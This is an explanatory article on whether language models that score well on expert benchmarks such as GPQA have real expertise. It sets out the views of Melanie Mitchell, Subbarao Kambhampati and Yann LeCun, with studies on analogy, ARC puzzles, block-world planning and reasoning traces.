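# Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and Subbarao Kambhampati on whether language models have expert understanding

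## What does "PhD-level" claim about a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Since 2024, AI companies have called their newest models "PhD-level" or "expert-level", largely because of their test scores. The computer scientists Melanie Mitchell, Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun doubt that the scores justify these labels. Their reasons differ, partly because people mean different things by the labels.

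### Where the phrase comes from

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well) to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 was the first model to beat experts with PhDs on the benchmark GPQA Diamond. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models.

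GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions and tried to make them hard to look up. Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, although they had free use of the web and took over half an hour on average. It also reports that people who held or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they spotted afterwards.

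The Diamond set, the hardest part of GPQA, contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The checkers' own scores can't serve as a fair comparison, because questions stayed in only if they answered them correctly. OpenAI therefore recruited its own experts with PhDs, who scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. On a single attempt o1 scored 77.3%, about fifteen questions more than the experts, and it scored 78.0% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers.

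o1's scores varied widely by subject. On single attempts it got 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, so in two of the three sciences it did no better than the experts' overall average. OpenAI wrote at the time that o1 was not "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. The mathematician Terence Tao tried o1 on research-style problems that same month and compared the experience to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He found that with many hints the model could reach a correct solution, but it did not come up with the key ideas by itself.

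OpenAI had dropped this caution by the following summer. In a briefing before the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, likened GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a PhD-level expert" (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). At the launch, he promised "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" (PBS, *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*), extending to every field a claim that had rested on 198 multiple-choice questions in three sciences. In its written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company offered "expert-level intelligence" for everyone.

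The best models have little room left to improve on GPQA. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and Google reported 91.9% on the Diamond set for its Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that leading physics benchmarks are also close to saturation, the point at which the best models answer nearly every question correctly, and that there are faults in the grading. Few people now dispute that models can beat PhDs at this kind of question, but they still disagree about what follows from it.

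### Answers, work and understanding

"PhD-level" can mean that a model gives correct answers to questions that normally take years of training. GPQA measures this fairly directly.

"PhD-level" can also mean that a model can reliably do an expert's work. A chemist with a doctorate chooses a problem, plans how to solve it, notices when a result looks wrong and changes course, all without being given four possible answers that include the right one. Altman's phrase "in anything" suggests this meaning to most listeners, who want an expert so they can get something done.

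"PhD-level" can also mean that a model understands the subject as a human expert does, and can explain why an answer is right and what would change if the facts were different.

Someone who can answer hard questions about organic chemistry has usually spent years in a laboratory, so an examiner can test the answers and infer the person's other skills in chemistry. This inference depends on how people gain expertise, and it may fail for a system with a very different history. Psychologists distinguish how a system does on a given test (performance) from the ability it has (competence). A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the general ability it is named after.

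A model's test performance can overstate its competence for several reasons. One is data contamination, in which the test items or close copies of them are in the training data, so the model may reproduce an answer instead of working it out. This can happen with any public benchmark if the model was trained after the benchmark's release. A model may also use a shortcut, an unintended pattern in the items that lets it answer correctly without the competence the test is meant to measure.

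Kambhampati's term "approximate retrieval" is broader than contamination. It means composing an answer from similar material in the training data, without the general ability to work it out. Contamination cannot explain a correct answer to a new question, but approximate retrieval might if the training data held enough similar questions.

### Two camps on understanding

Understanding is the hardest of these to test, because researchers do not agree on what would count as it. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022, published in PNAS in 2023), Mitchell and Krakauer described the field as divided. They cited a 2022 survey that asked language researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

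One camp holds that language models do understand, though not yet at a human level. Its members cite the models' fluent conversation, their scores on tests of reading and reasoning, and their steady improvement with larger networks and more data. Some also argue that text might be enough for understanding because a word's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, so a model that captures how words relate has captured a good part of what they mean.

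The other camp replies that training on text teaches the form of language without its meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle", which a person connects with a sensation but a language model can connect only with other words. This camp also distrusts the impression that fluent text makes on readers. Its members call this impression the Eliza effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that some users believed understood them.

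Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding rests on concepts, which are internal models of things and events that include what causes what. These models let people predict what will happen in unfamiliar conditions, draw analogies, reason about what would have happened otherwise, and explain themselves to others. Mitchell and Krakauer saw only "limited sparks" of these abilities in the language models of 2022.

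They left the question open, though. They asked whether statistical patterns on a huge enough scale might produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, and whether it would then still make sense to call the patterns shortcuts. They suggested that such systems may have a new kind of understanding, suited to different problems from ours. They also recalled an old complaint that quantum mechanics lets physicists calculate without a conceptual grasp of what they are calculating. Physicists are still experts, so lacking a conceptual grasp in one area does not settle whether a person or a system has expertise.

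### What the three researchers dispute

Melanie Mitchell works at the Santa Fe Institute and studies how people and machines form concepts and analogies. She disputes that a model's correct answers show anything more general, mainly because a test built for humans may not measure the same thing in a machine.

Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, has spent his career on automated planning, the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. He disputes that language models' abilities are reliable. He thinks they retrieve plans and reasoning steps that look right, without having a sound procedure for producing them. He has tested this on models including o1.

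Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks, and he led AI research at Meta for many years. He disputes that language models have understanding. He thinks a system trained on text lacks a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, especially after an action. Without one, he argues, it cannot plan the way people and animals do.

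### What models have done beyond tests

All three formed their views when the evidence was mostly benchmarks. By the end of 2026 it also included research done with language models, most strikingly in mathematics.

In October 2026, AI systems at two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes $2^n$ steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but under the hypothesis, no method can reduce it below some fixed fraction of *n* in the worst cases.

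The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gets below every such fraction as *n* grows. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core on October 16 with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens (fragments of words). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The result also has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of it.

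The result won't help anyone solve puzzles faster. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every possibility until the input reaches $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result's importance is theoretical, because every proof that a problem is hard "if the hypothesis holds" has lost its premise. It matters to the argument about expertise because no training set contained the answer, which rules out contamination as an explanation. Approximate retrieval is harder to rule out, since the proof draws on a large existing literature, but the term would have to be used very loosely to cover a result that specialists in that literature had not found.

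A few weeks later, on November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Two organizations that work on Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis the day after the announcement.

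This proof was a collaboration. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No explanatory paper accompanied the proof, so mathematicians could be sure that the hypothesis was true before they had a readable account of why. Mitchell and Krakauer count the ability to explain as one mark of understanding.

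Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *TheoPhysEval*, using 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone from a neighboring specialty considerably longer. Many contributors changed the setup of a calculation from one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 right for an average of under $3 per problem. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions.

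One of the problems is close to a direct test of retrieval. The task is to calculate a quantity connected with black holes in a four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper solves a similar case in five dimensions. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, made the kind of error expected from approximate retrieval, using the five-dimensional formulas where they did not apply. Astra solved the problem. But retrieval plainly contributes to the strong results too. Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems, many of which need detailed formulas from the literature, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorized large parts of it.

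The researchers ran each model only once in each condition, and they could not rule out that problems had leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems. The researchers chose calculations that extend known techniques and included no famous open questions. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a physicist's work, after someone has built a theory and picked a question worth asking about it. In the researchers' experience, current agents (models with tools that let them act on their own) are poor at switching to a better problem when the first proves too hard, and the new problems they propose tend to be dull. The researchers could not quantify this and said that other physicists might have had a different experience.

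OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish tasks from its own ordinary research work without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

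The kind of task mattered at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Human researchers also leave some tasks unfinished, so a 46% success rate does not put agents 54 points behind a person. But an employer who hired a PhD on the strength of an exam would not expect such a large gap between two routine parts of the job. The rates are also changing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR.

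## Mitchell: can a model answer correctly without grasping the concept?

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an account of her keynote at the AI conference NeurIPS 2025, Mitchell explains why she doubts that a high score shows a general ability. She returned to these reasons in June 2026 in *Jagged Intelligence*, a Yale Review essay for general readers.

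### Why a score can overstate ability

The simplest reason a model can answer correctly without grasping the concept is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in its training data. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had trained on the earlier problems.

Shortcuts can inflate a score even when every test item is new. Mitchell's example is a neural network from 2018 that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was highly accurate, partly because rulers often appeared in the photographs of malignant lesions but not in the others, and the network was more likely to answer "malignant" when a photograph included one.

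Most benchmark reports also give only accuracy, which does not show whether a model would still answer correctly if the questions changed slightly. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The small kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. Every model they tested did substantially worse on such problems than on the originals.

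A test can avoid these faults and still lack construct validity. Mitchell thinks most AI benchmarks lack it, because their scores rarely predict how well a system works in practice. She is especially wary of exams written for people, such as IQ tests and the bar exam, because their designers could assume that no test taker had memorized thousands of books and much of the internet, which isn't true of a language model.

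### Clever Hans and control experiments

Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, because those psychologists also can't assume that their subjects think like adult humans. Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. When asked for 14 plus 12, he tapped his hoof 26 times. He could do this even when his trainer was absent, and an official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

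The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer, though neither should matter to a horse that can add. Pfungst concluded that Hans was watching for slight, unconscious changes in the questioner's expression as Hans reached the right number.

Pfungst's tests were control experiments that removed something that mattered only under the rival explanation, to see whether the performance continued. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes a similar test of an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer them without the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave clues to the answers.

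Mitchell's advice to researchers comes down to six principles:

1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in babies, animals and machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments for other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability carries over.
4. Investigate how the system produces its answers.
5. Separate performance from competence.
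6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

Psychologists can spend years on one such dispute. In a 2007 experiment, infants saw one puppet help a climbing puppet up a hill and another push it down, and they preferred the helper. A second group noticed in 2012 that the climbing puppet had bounced only when it was helped, and found that infants chose the puppet associated with the bouncing. The first team's lead author defended the original result, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says this kind of repeated testing is rare in AI.

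### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat or nearly matched people on four tests of analogy. One test used strings of letters. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, how should *pqrs* change? The expected answer is *pqrt*, which replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But a model has seen the alphabet in its usual order many times, so it might produce the *t* from familiarity.

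Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested this by changing the alphabet and telling the solver the new order. Suppose *t* and *w* trade places, giving *p, q, r, s, w, u, v, t*. The rule is the same as before, but *w* now follows *s*, so the answer becomes *pqrw*. A solver relying on the usual order would still answer *pqrt*. Other versions replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. People did about as well as on the original problems, while the GPT models did substantially worse. Lewis and Mitchell saw much the same pattern in most of their variations on digit puzzles and story analogies.

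Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, drew the opposite conclusion from similar tasks. The disagreement is partly about whether a wrong answer shows that the model missed the analogy. To reach *pqrw*, a solver must see the analogy and also keep its place in an unfamiliar sequence, so a model could see the analogy and still answer wrongly because it lost its place.

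Mitchell accepts that a model can fail a test of an ability it has. She cites work by Hu and Frank in which small language models gave grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, yet did badly when asked to judge the grammar. So a low score on altered alphabets shows that a model's performance is fragile, but not which step failed. Researchers can learn more by asking the model for the rule as well as the answer, as Mitchell's group did with a different set of puzzles.

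### Right grids, wrong rules

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, with each pair showing a grid before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the tasks to require only basic human concepts, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. People average 64% on one public set. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on another set soon after the 2024 ARC competition, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per task.

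ConceptARC, which Mitchell and two colleagues released in 2023, has 480 easier tasks built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Models did badly on it at first. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reported a "large gap" between people and both versions of GPT-4.

Two years later, the best model had caught up with people in accuracy. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, giving them each grid as rows of numbers that stood for colors. The models got 77%, 66% and 60% of the grids right, respectively. People, who saw the colors, got 73%.

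Mitchell and her colleagues also asked the models to state each rule in words. In one task, Claude gave the intended rule, which is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the numbers that stood for colors, and remove the first two. That rule fits the examples, but the numbers are arbitrary, and applying it produced the wrong grid. In another task, the answer is the color in the middle. Claude looked for the least common numbers and picked the second smallest of them, which happened to be right.

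According to Mitchell's summary, the models stated the intended rule for about 70% of their correct grids, compared with about 90% for people. More exactly, 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's.

The 90% figure for people is less certain than it looks, because it leaves out rules that Beger and colleagues could not classify. These were about 19% of the rules that went with people's correct grids. If all of them were unintended or wrong, people would have had the intended rule only 74% of the time, about the same as o3. People also never saw the number codes, so they couldn't have used them. The researchers grant that people might take similar shortcuts if given numbers, which nobody has tested. But their main point doesn't depend on the comparison with people, because the models' rules show that a model can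 produce a correct grid without the intended concept.

This assumes that the stated rules reflect how the models reached their answers. In over 90% of the cases that the researchers checked, the grid matched the rule. But when they ran 48 test cases three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases. The results describe general tendencies, and a model may well solve the same task differently on another run.

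Accuracy on the grids alone can also understate what a model grasps. When o3 was given the tasks as images and could write and run code, it produced only 29% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40%. For Gemini, the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they couldn't carry out a change even when they could describe it.

Another way to test whether a model grasps a concept is to make it apply the same rule many times. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open-weight models they tested, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of tasks ($0.63^{10}$), so it seems to have applied some rules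 reliably and others only in part.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that tasks requiring the same operation, such as recoloring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity inside the models, even when the rules and scenes differed. This suggests that the models form some general concepts of their own, organized more around operations than around the benchmark's 16 concepts. The researchers have not shown that the models use these patterns to find their answers.

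### One rule, five uses

In 2025, Marina Mancoridis and colleagues gave the name "Potemkin understanding" to a convincing appearance of understanding with little actual understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great. A test samples only a few uses of a concept. This works for people because they misunderstand concepts in familiar ways, so someone who passes can usually answer related questions. A model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, pass the same test, and then fail a related question.

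Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied this idea to ARC. They showed five models the examples from each of 400 public tasks and asked for the usual answer grid. In separate sessions, they also asked the models to use the rule in five other ways:

- definition: write a program that carries out the rule;
- classification: judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes;
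- constrained generation: invent a new pair that follows the rule;
- editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule without changing too much of it;
- inversion: start from an "after" grid and find a "before" grid that would lead to it.

The researchers then repeated the test on 50 new tasks they had made by hand. The table gives the results in percent. The "if independent" column shows the share of tasks a model would pass in all five ways if passing in one way made it no more or less likely to pass in the others. This share is the product of the model's five separate scores.

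| Model | Answer grid, public tasks | All five uses, public tasks | All five if independent, public tasks | Answer grid, new tasks | All five uses, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 58 | 40 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 38 | 30 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 47 | 34 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73 | 21 | 8 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 | 39 | 20 | 17 | 2 |

On the public tasks, scores fell from 63–89% for the answer grid to 21–58% for all five uses. Much of this drop comes from requiring all five to be right at once. A model that gets each use right 85% of the time, independently, will get all five right on only $0.85^5 \approx 44\%$ of tasks. Every model scored 7 to 19 points higher than this calculation predicts from its own results, because a task that is easy in one way tends to be easy in the others.

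The separate scores are more informative than the combined one. Claude got 88% of the answer grids right, but it wrote a correct program for only 67% of the tasks and classified all five pairs correctly for 72%. It scored 91% on inversion. Kimi got the fewest answer grids right, yet it passed all five parts nearly twice as often as MiniMax and about as often as Claude. So a standard ARC score is a poor guide to what else a model can do with a rule.

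Beger, Yi and Mitchell also tested whether asking for different uses reveals more failures than asking for the same use repeatedly. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed all five parts. Trying each part once turned up at least one failure 25.5% of the time, while trying a single part five times did so 20.2% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it nearly disappears without constrained generation (15.0% against 14.4%). Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, which was common. In ten rounds of retesting, GPT-5.4 failed at least once on 15 of the 20 tasks.

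The most direct evidence of Potemkin understanding comes from models contradicting themselves. The researchers took cases in which a model had written a program that solved the task's examples, then compared the program's output with the model's other answers. The output matched 99% of the right answers on public tasks but only 21% of the wrong ones, so most of the mistakes did not come from a wrong rule.

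That 21% does not measure how often models contradict themselves, because a correct program and a wrong answer will almost always conflict. A better estimate, based on the researchers' counts, is that after writing a correct program, the models contradicted it in about 8% of their other answers on the public tasks and about 24% on the new ones. The 24% rate is high for a rule the model has already written out correctly, though people also make slips when they apply rules they know.

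The scores of 1–8% on the new tasks need more caution. Models were also much worse at producing the ordinary answer grids for these tasks than for the public ones, scoring 17–64%. Some models had probably trained on the public tasks, which would have raised their scores on those, but the new tasks may also be harder. Nobody measured how well people do on them. The researchers kept a new task if at least one colleague other than its author could produce the answer grid, and they did not test people on the five uses. Many people who can solve an ARC puzzle couldn't write a program for it.

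The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, which can lower scores. Claude's score for all five uses on the public tasks fell from 38% to 22% without a thinking budget. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra might do much better. PotARCin gives good reason to test a skill in several ways, but its scores are weak evidence of the limits of the best models at the end of 2026.

### Mitchell on uneven ability and mathematics

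Mitchell's 2026 essay is about what researchers call "jagged intelligence". A person who is good at one thing is usually good at similar things, but a model can do advanced mathematics and then fail a problem for schoolchildren. She also objects to judging whether AI can do a job by testing it on separate tasks. In 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Mitchell points out that ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists. Reading scans is only part of their work, and most jobs require people to relate tasks to one another and adapt when circumstances change.

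She was more impressed by AI's work in mathematics. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine asked her about the unit distance problem, an old question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an AI system had solved by combining two areas of mathematics in a new way. Mitchell called this creative, but she wasn't sure what it would mean for a model to transfer its knowledge to a new area of mathematics if it had already trained on nearly all of them.

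She also wanted to know how many wrong paths the system had tried and how it had recognized the right one. She recalled an early program by Douglas Lenat that combined hundreds of mathematical ideas, produced mostly junk, and needed a person to pick out the interesting results. A computer could check the proofs that followed in the autumn, but it could not judge whether the results were worth proving.

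Mitchell cited an old saying in AI that hard things are easy and easy things are hard. Pure mathematics, which people treat as the height of intelligence, may suit machines better than open-ended work whose answers can't be checked with a proof. She left open whether success in mathematics would spread to other fields or, like Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, fail to lead to comparable successes elsewhere.

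Mitchell doubts that there is a single "real" understanding for models to have or lack. A chatbot can write a coherent short story and then fail at questions about it, so it understands the story in one way and not in another. Deep understanding, she suggested, might mean understanding something in many of these ways at once. In March she had told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that language models did not yet have the capacity for world models and analogy needed to deal with novelty. The results of October and November make that claim hard to maintain for mathematics, where models have found ideas that specialists had missed. They fit better with her view that understanding comes in many kinds, since a model could then be exceptional at proofs and still unreliable with a rule about colored grids.

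## Kambhampati: do language models plan, or retrieve plans?

Kambhampati's best-known experiment resembles Mitchell's tests with altered alphabets, because it keeps the structure of a problem and changes the words. He uses planning problems, where a computer can check every answer exactly.

### Stacking blocks in familiar and unfamiliar words

In *PlanBench* (2022), Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues from Kambhampati's group turned problems from planning competitions into a benchmark for language models. The best-known problems come from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block, or unstack it. It can't move a block that has another on top.

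In slides for a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Kambhampati used the Sussman anomaly, a block-stacking problem known in planning research, as an example of a problem language models failed. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first meets half the goal but leaves A at the bottom of the stack. If the solver instead moves C aside and puts A on B, it meets the other half, but B is then stuck under A and can't be moved onto C.

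A program checks the model's plan by treating a state *s* as a set of facts, such as "C is on A" and "the hand is empty". Each action *a* has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes. The program confirms that the preconditions hold, $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and then works out the next state:

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

It does this for every step. The plan is valid if every action was possible when its turn came and the final state contains the goal. The plan doesn't have to be the shortest one. In one of PlanBench's examples, GPT-4 moved a block it could have left alone and took six steps when four would have been enough, and the plan still counted as a success.

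Mystery Blocksworld is the same game with misleading words. "C is on A" becomes "C craves A", and holding a block becomes "pain". Here is the solution to the three-block problem in both versions:

| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C |
| 3 | pick up B | attack B |
| 4 | stack B on C | overcome B from C |
| 5 | pick up A | attack A |
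| 6 | stack A on B | overcome A from B |

The prompt states all the rules in the new words, so the solver has everything it needs. A model's training data probably contains many descriptions of people stacking blocks, which the model could combine into a plausible plan without working anything out. The data contains far fewer accounts of feasting C from A. If a model solves the original version but fails the reworded one, Kambhampati infers that it was relying on approximate retrieval.

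A classical planner is a program that searches through possible states for a route to the goal. It uses names only to tell things apart. If every name changes consistently, each action has the same preconditions and effects as before, so the planner finds the same plan under the new names.

People are not classical planners, and many would find Mystery Blocksworld confusing. A lower score could therefore come from the distracting words or from a lack of planning ability.

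### From approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning

About a week after OpenAI released o1-preview, the early version of o1, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared it with ordinary language models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. LRM stands for "large reasoning model", Kambhampati's name for a reasoning model.

The best ordinary model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the plain problems but only 10% of the disguised ones, even when the researchers told it how to translate the disguised words back into plain ones. Language models are good at translation, so confusing vocabulary alone doesn't easily explain this gap.

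o1-preview did much better. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In case OpenAI had trained it on Mystery Blocksworld, the researchers wrote a new version with random strings for names, and it solved 37.3% of those. Earlier models had scored zero on tests of that kind.

It was much less reliable on longer problems. On 110 plain problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. The researchers also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognized 27 of them, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a full plan for 54. It also called 11.5% of solvable problems impossible when they were written with random strings.

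o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and took 40 seconds on average for a plain problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 in every version. It took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer, at almost no cost, and its answers come with a guarantee of correctness. However, Fast Downward needs someone to write out the problem in a formal language first, while a language model can start from ordinary English.

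These results led Kambhampati and his colleagues, who had called language models approximate retrievers, to write that o1 seemed to have been trained as an "approximate reasoner". This was a considerable concession, since he now objected mainly that o1 was expensive and unreliable, rather than that it only retrieved.

### Let the model guess and a program check

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues had already proposed a way to use models that can't be trusted to plan alone. Their 2024 paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, pairs a language model with outside checkers. The model generates a plan, and a checker either accepts it or sends back what is wrong with it so the model can try again. The checker has to be sound, meaning it never accepts an invalid plan.

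In earlier tests that Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati cite, this method solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems about delivering packages. It failed to solve the rest, but did not give the user wrong plans for them. A language model can also help by, for example, turning a vague request into a formal description, though a person may need to correct it.

That last idea has worked well since. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models write and repair the formal description, then used a classical planner to find the plan. In the 2026 version of their tests, GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49% on four sets of PlanBench problems on its own, and between 90% and 100% with the planner. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) see a wider move in this direction, with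 models writing solvers that people can verify once and then run many times with little compute.

Lean, which checked the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, verifies proofs roughly as PlanBench's program verifies plans. But a sound checker needs exactly stated rules and goals, and much of an expert's work, such as choosing which experiment to run, has neither.

### Does a reasoning trace explain the answer?

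A reasoning trace often reads like a person thinking aloud, with words like "wait" and "aha." DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes the reasoning model R1, presented an "aha moment" in R1's traces as one of the model's most impressive behaviors. If traces record how a model reaches its answers, they are good evidence that it reasons as an expert does.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that the text a model writes before its answer, often called a trace, may not be reasoning. They accept that writing a trace improves a model's answers. But developers usually reward a reasoning model for the right answer and ignore the trace, so nothing in this training pushes the trace to be correct.

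This is very hard to test on R1, which can write pages of ambiguous English about a simple problem. So in *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mazes, using traces that a program could check. Each maze was a 30-by-30 grid, and the model had to give a path from start to goal.

The correct traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each point, A\* explores the square *n* with the lowest value of

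$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g(n)* is the number of steps from the start and *h(n)* is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The trace is a log of the squares that A\* considered, with both numbers for each.

The researchers trained three models on 500,000 mazes each. One saw only mazes and correct paths. Another also saw the correct A\* log before each path. The third saw a log from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the maze in question. They then tested the models on 1,000 new mazes:

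| Training data | Correct paths (%) | Correct paths with a valid trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0 | – |
| Correct logs | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Swapped logs | 83.3 | 0 |

The model trained on swapped, irrelevant logs did slightly better than the one trained on correct logs. When the researchers trained models on cave-like mazes instead, the gap was much larger, with 89.1% accuracy for swapped logs and 56.2% for correct ones. But replacing only some of the correct logs with swapped ones lowered accuracy, which recovered only when most of the logs were swapped. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the logs matters more than their meaning.

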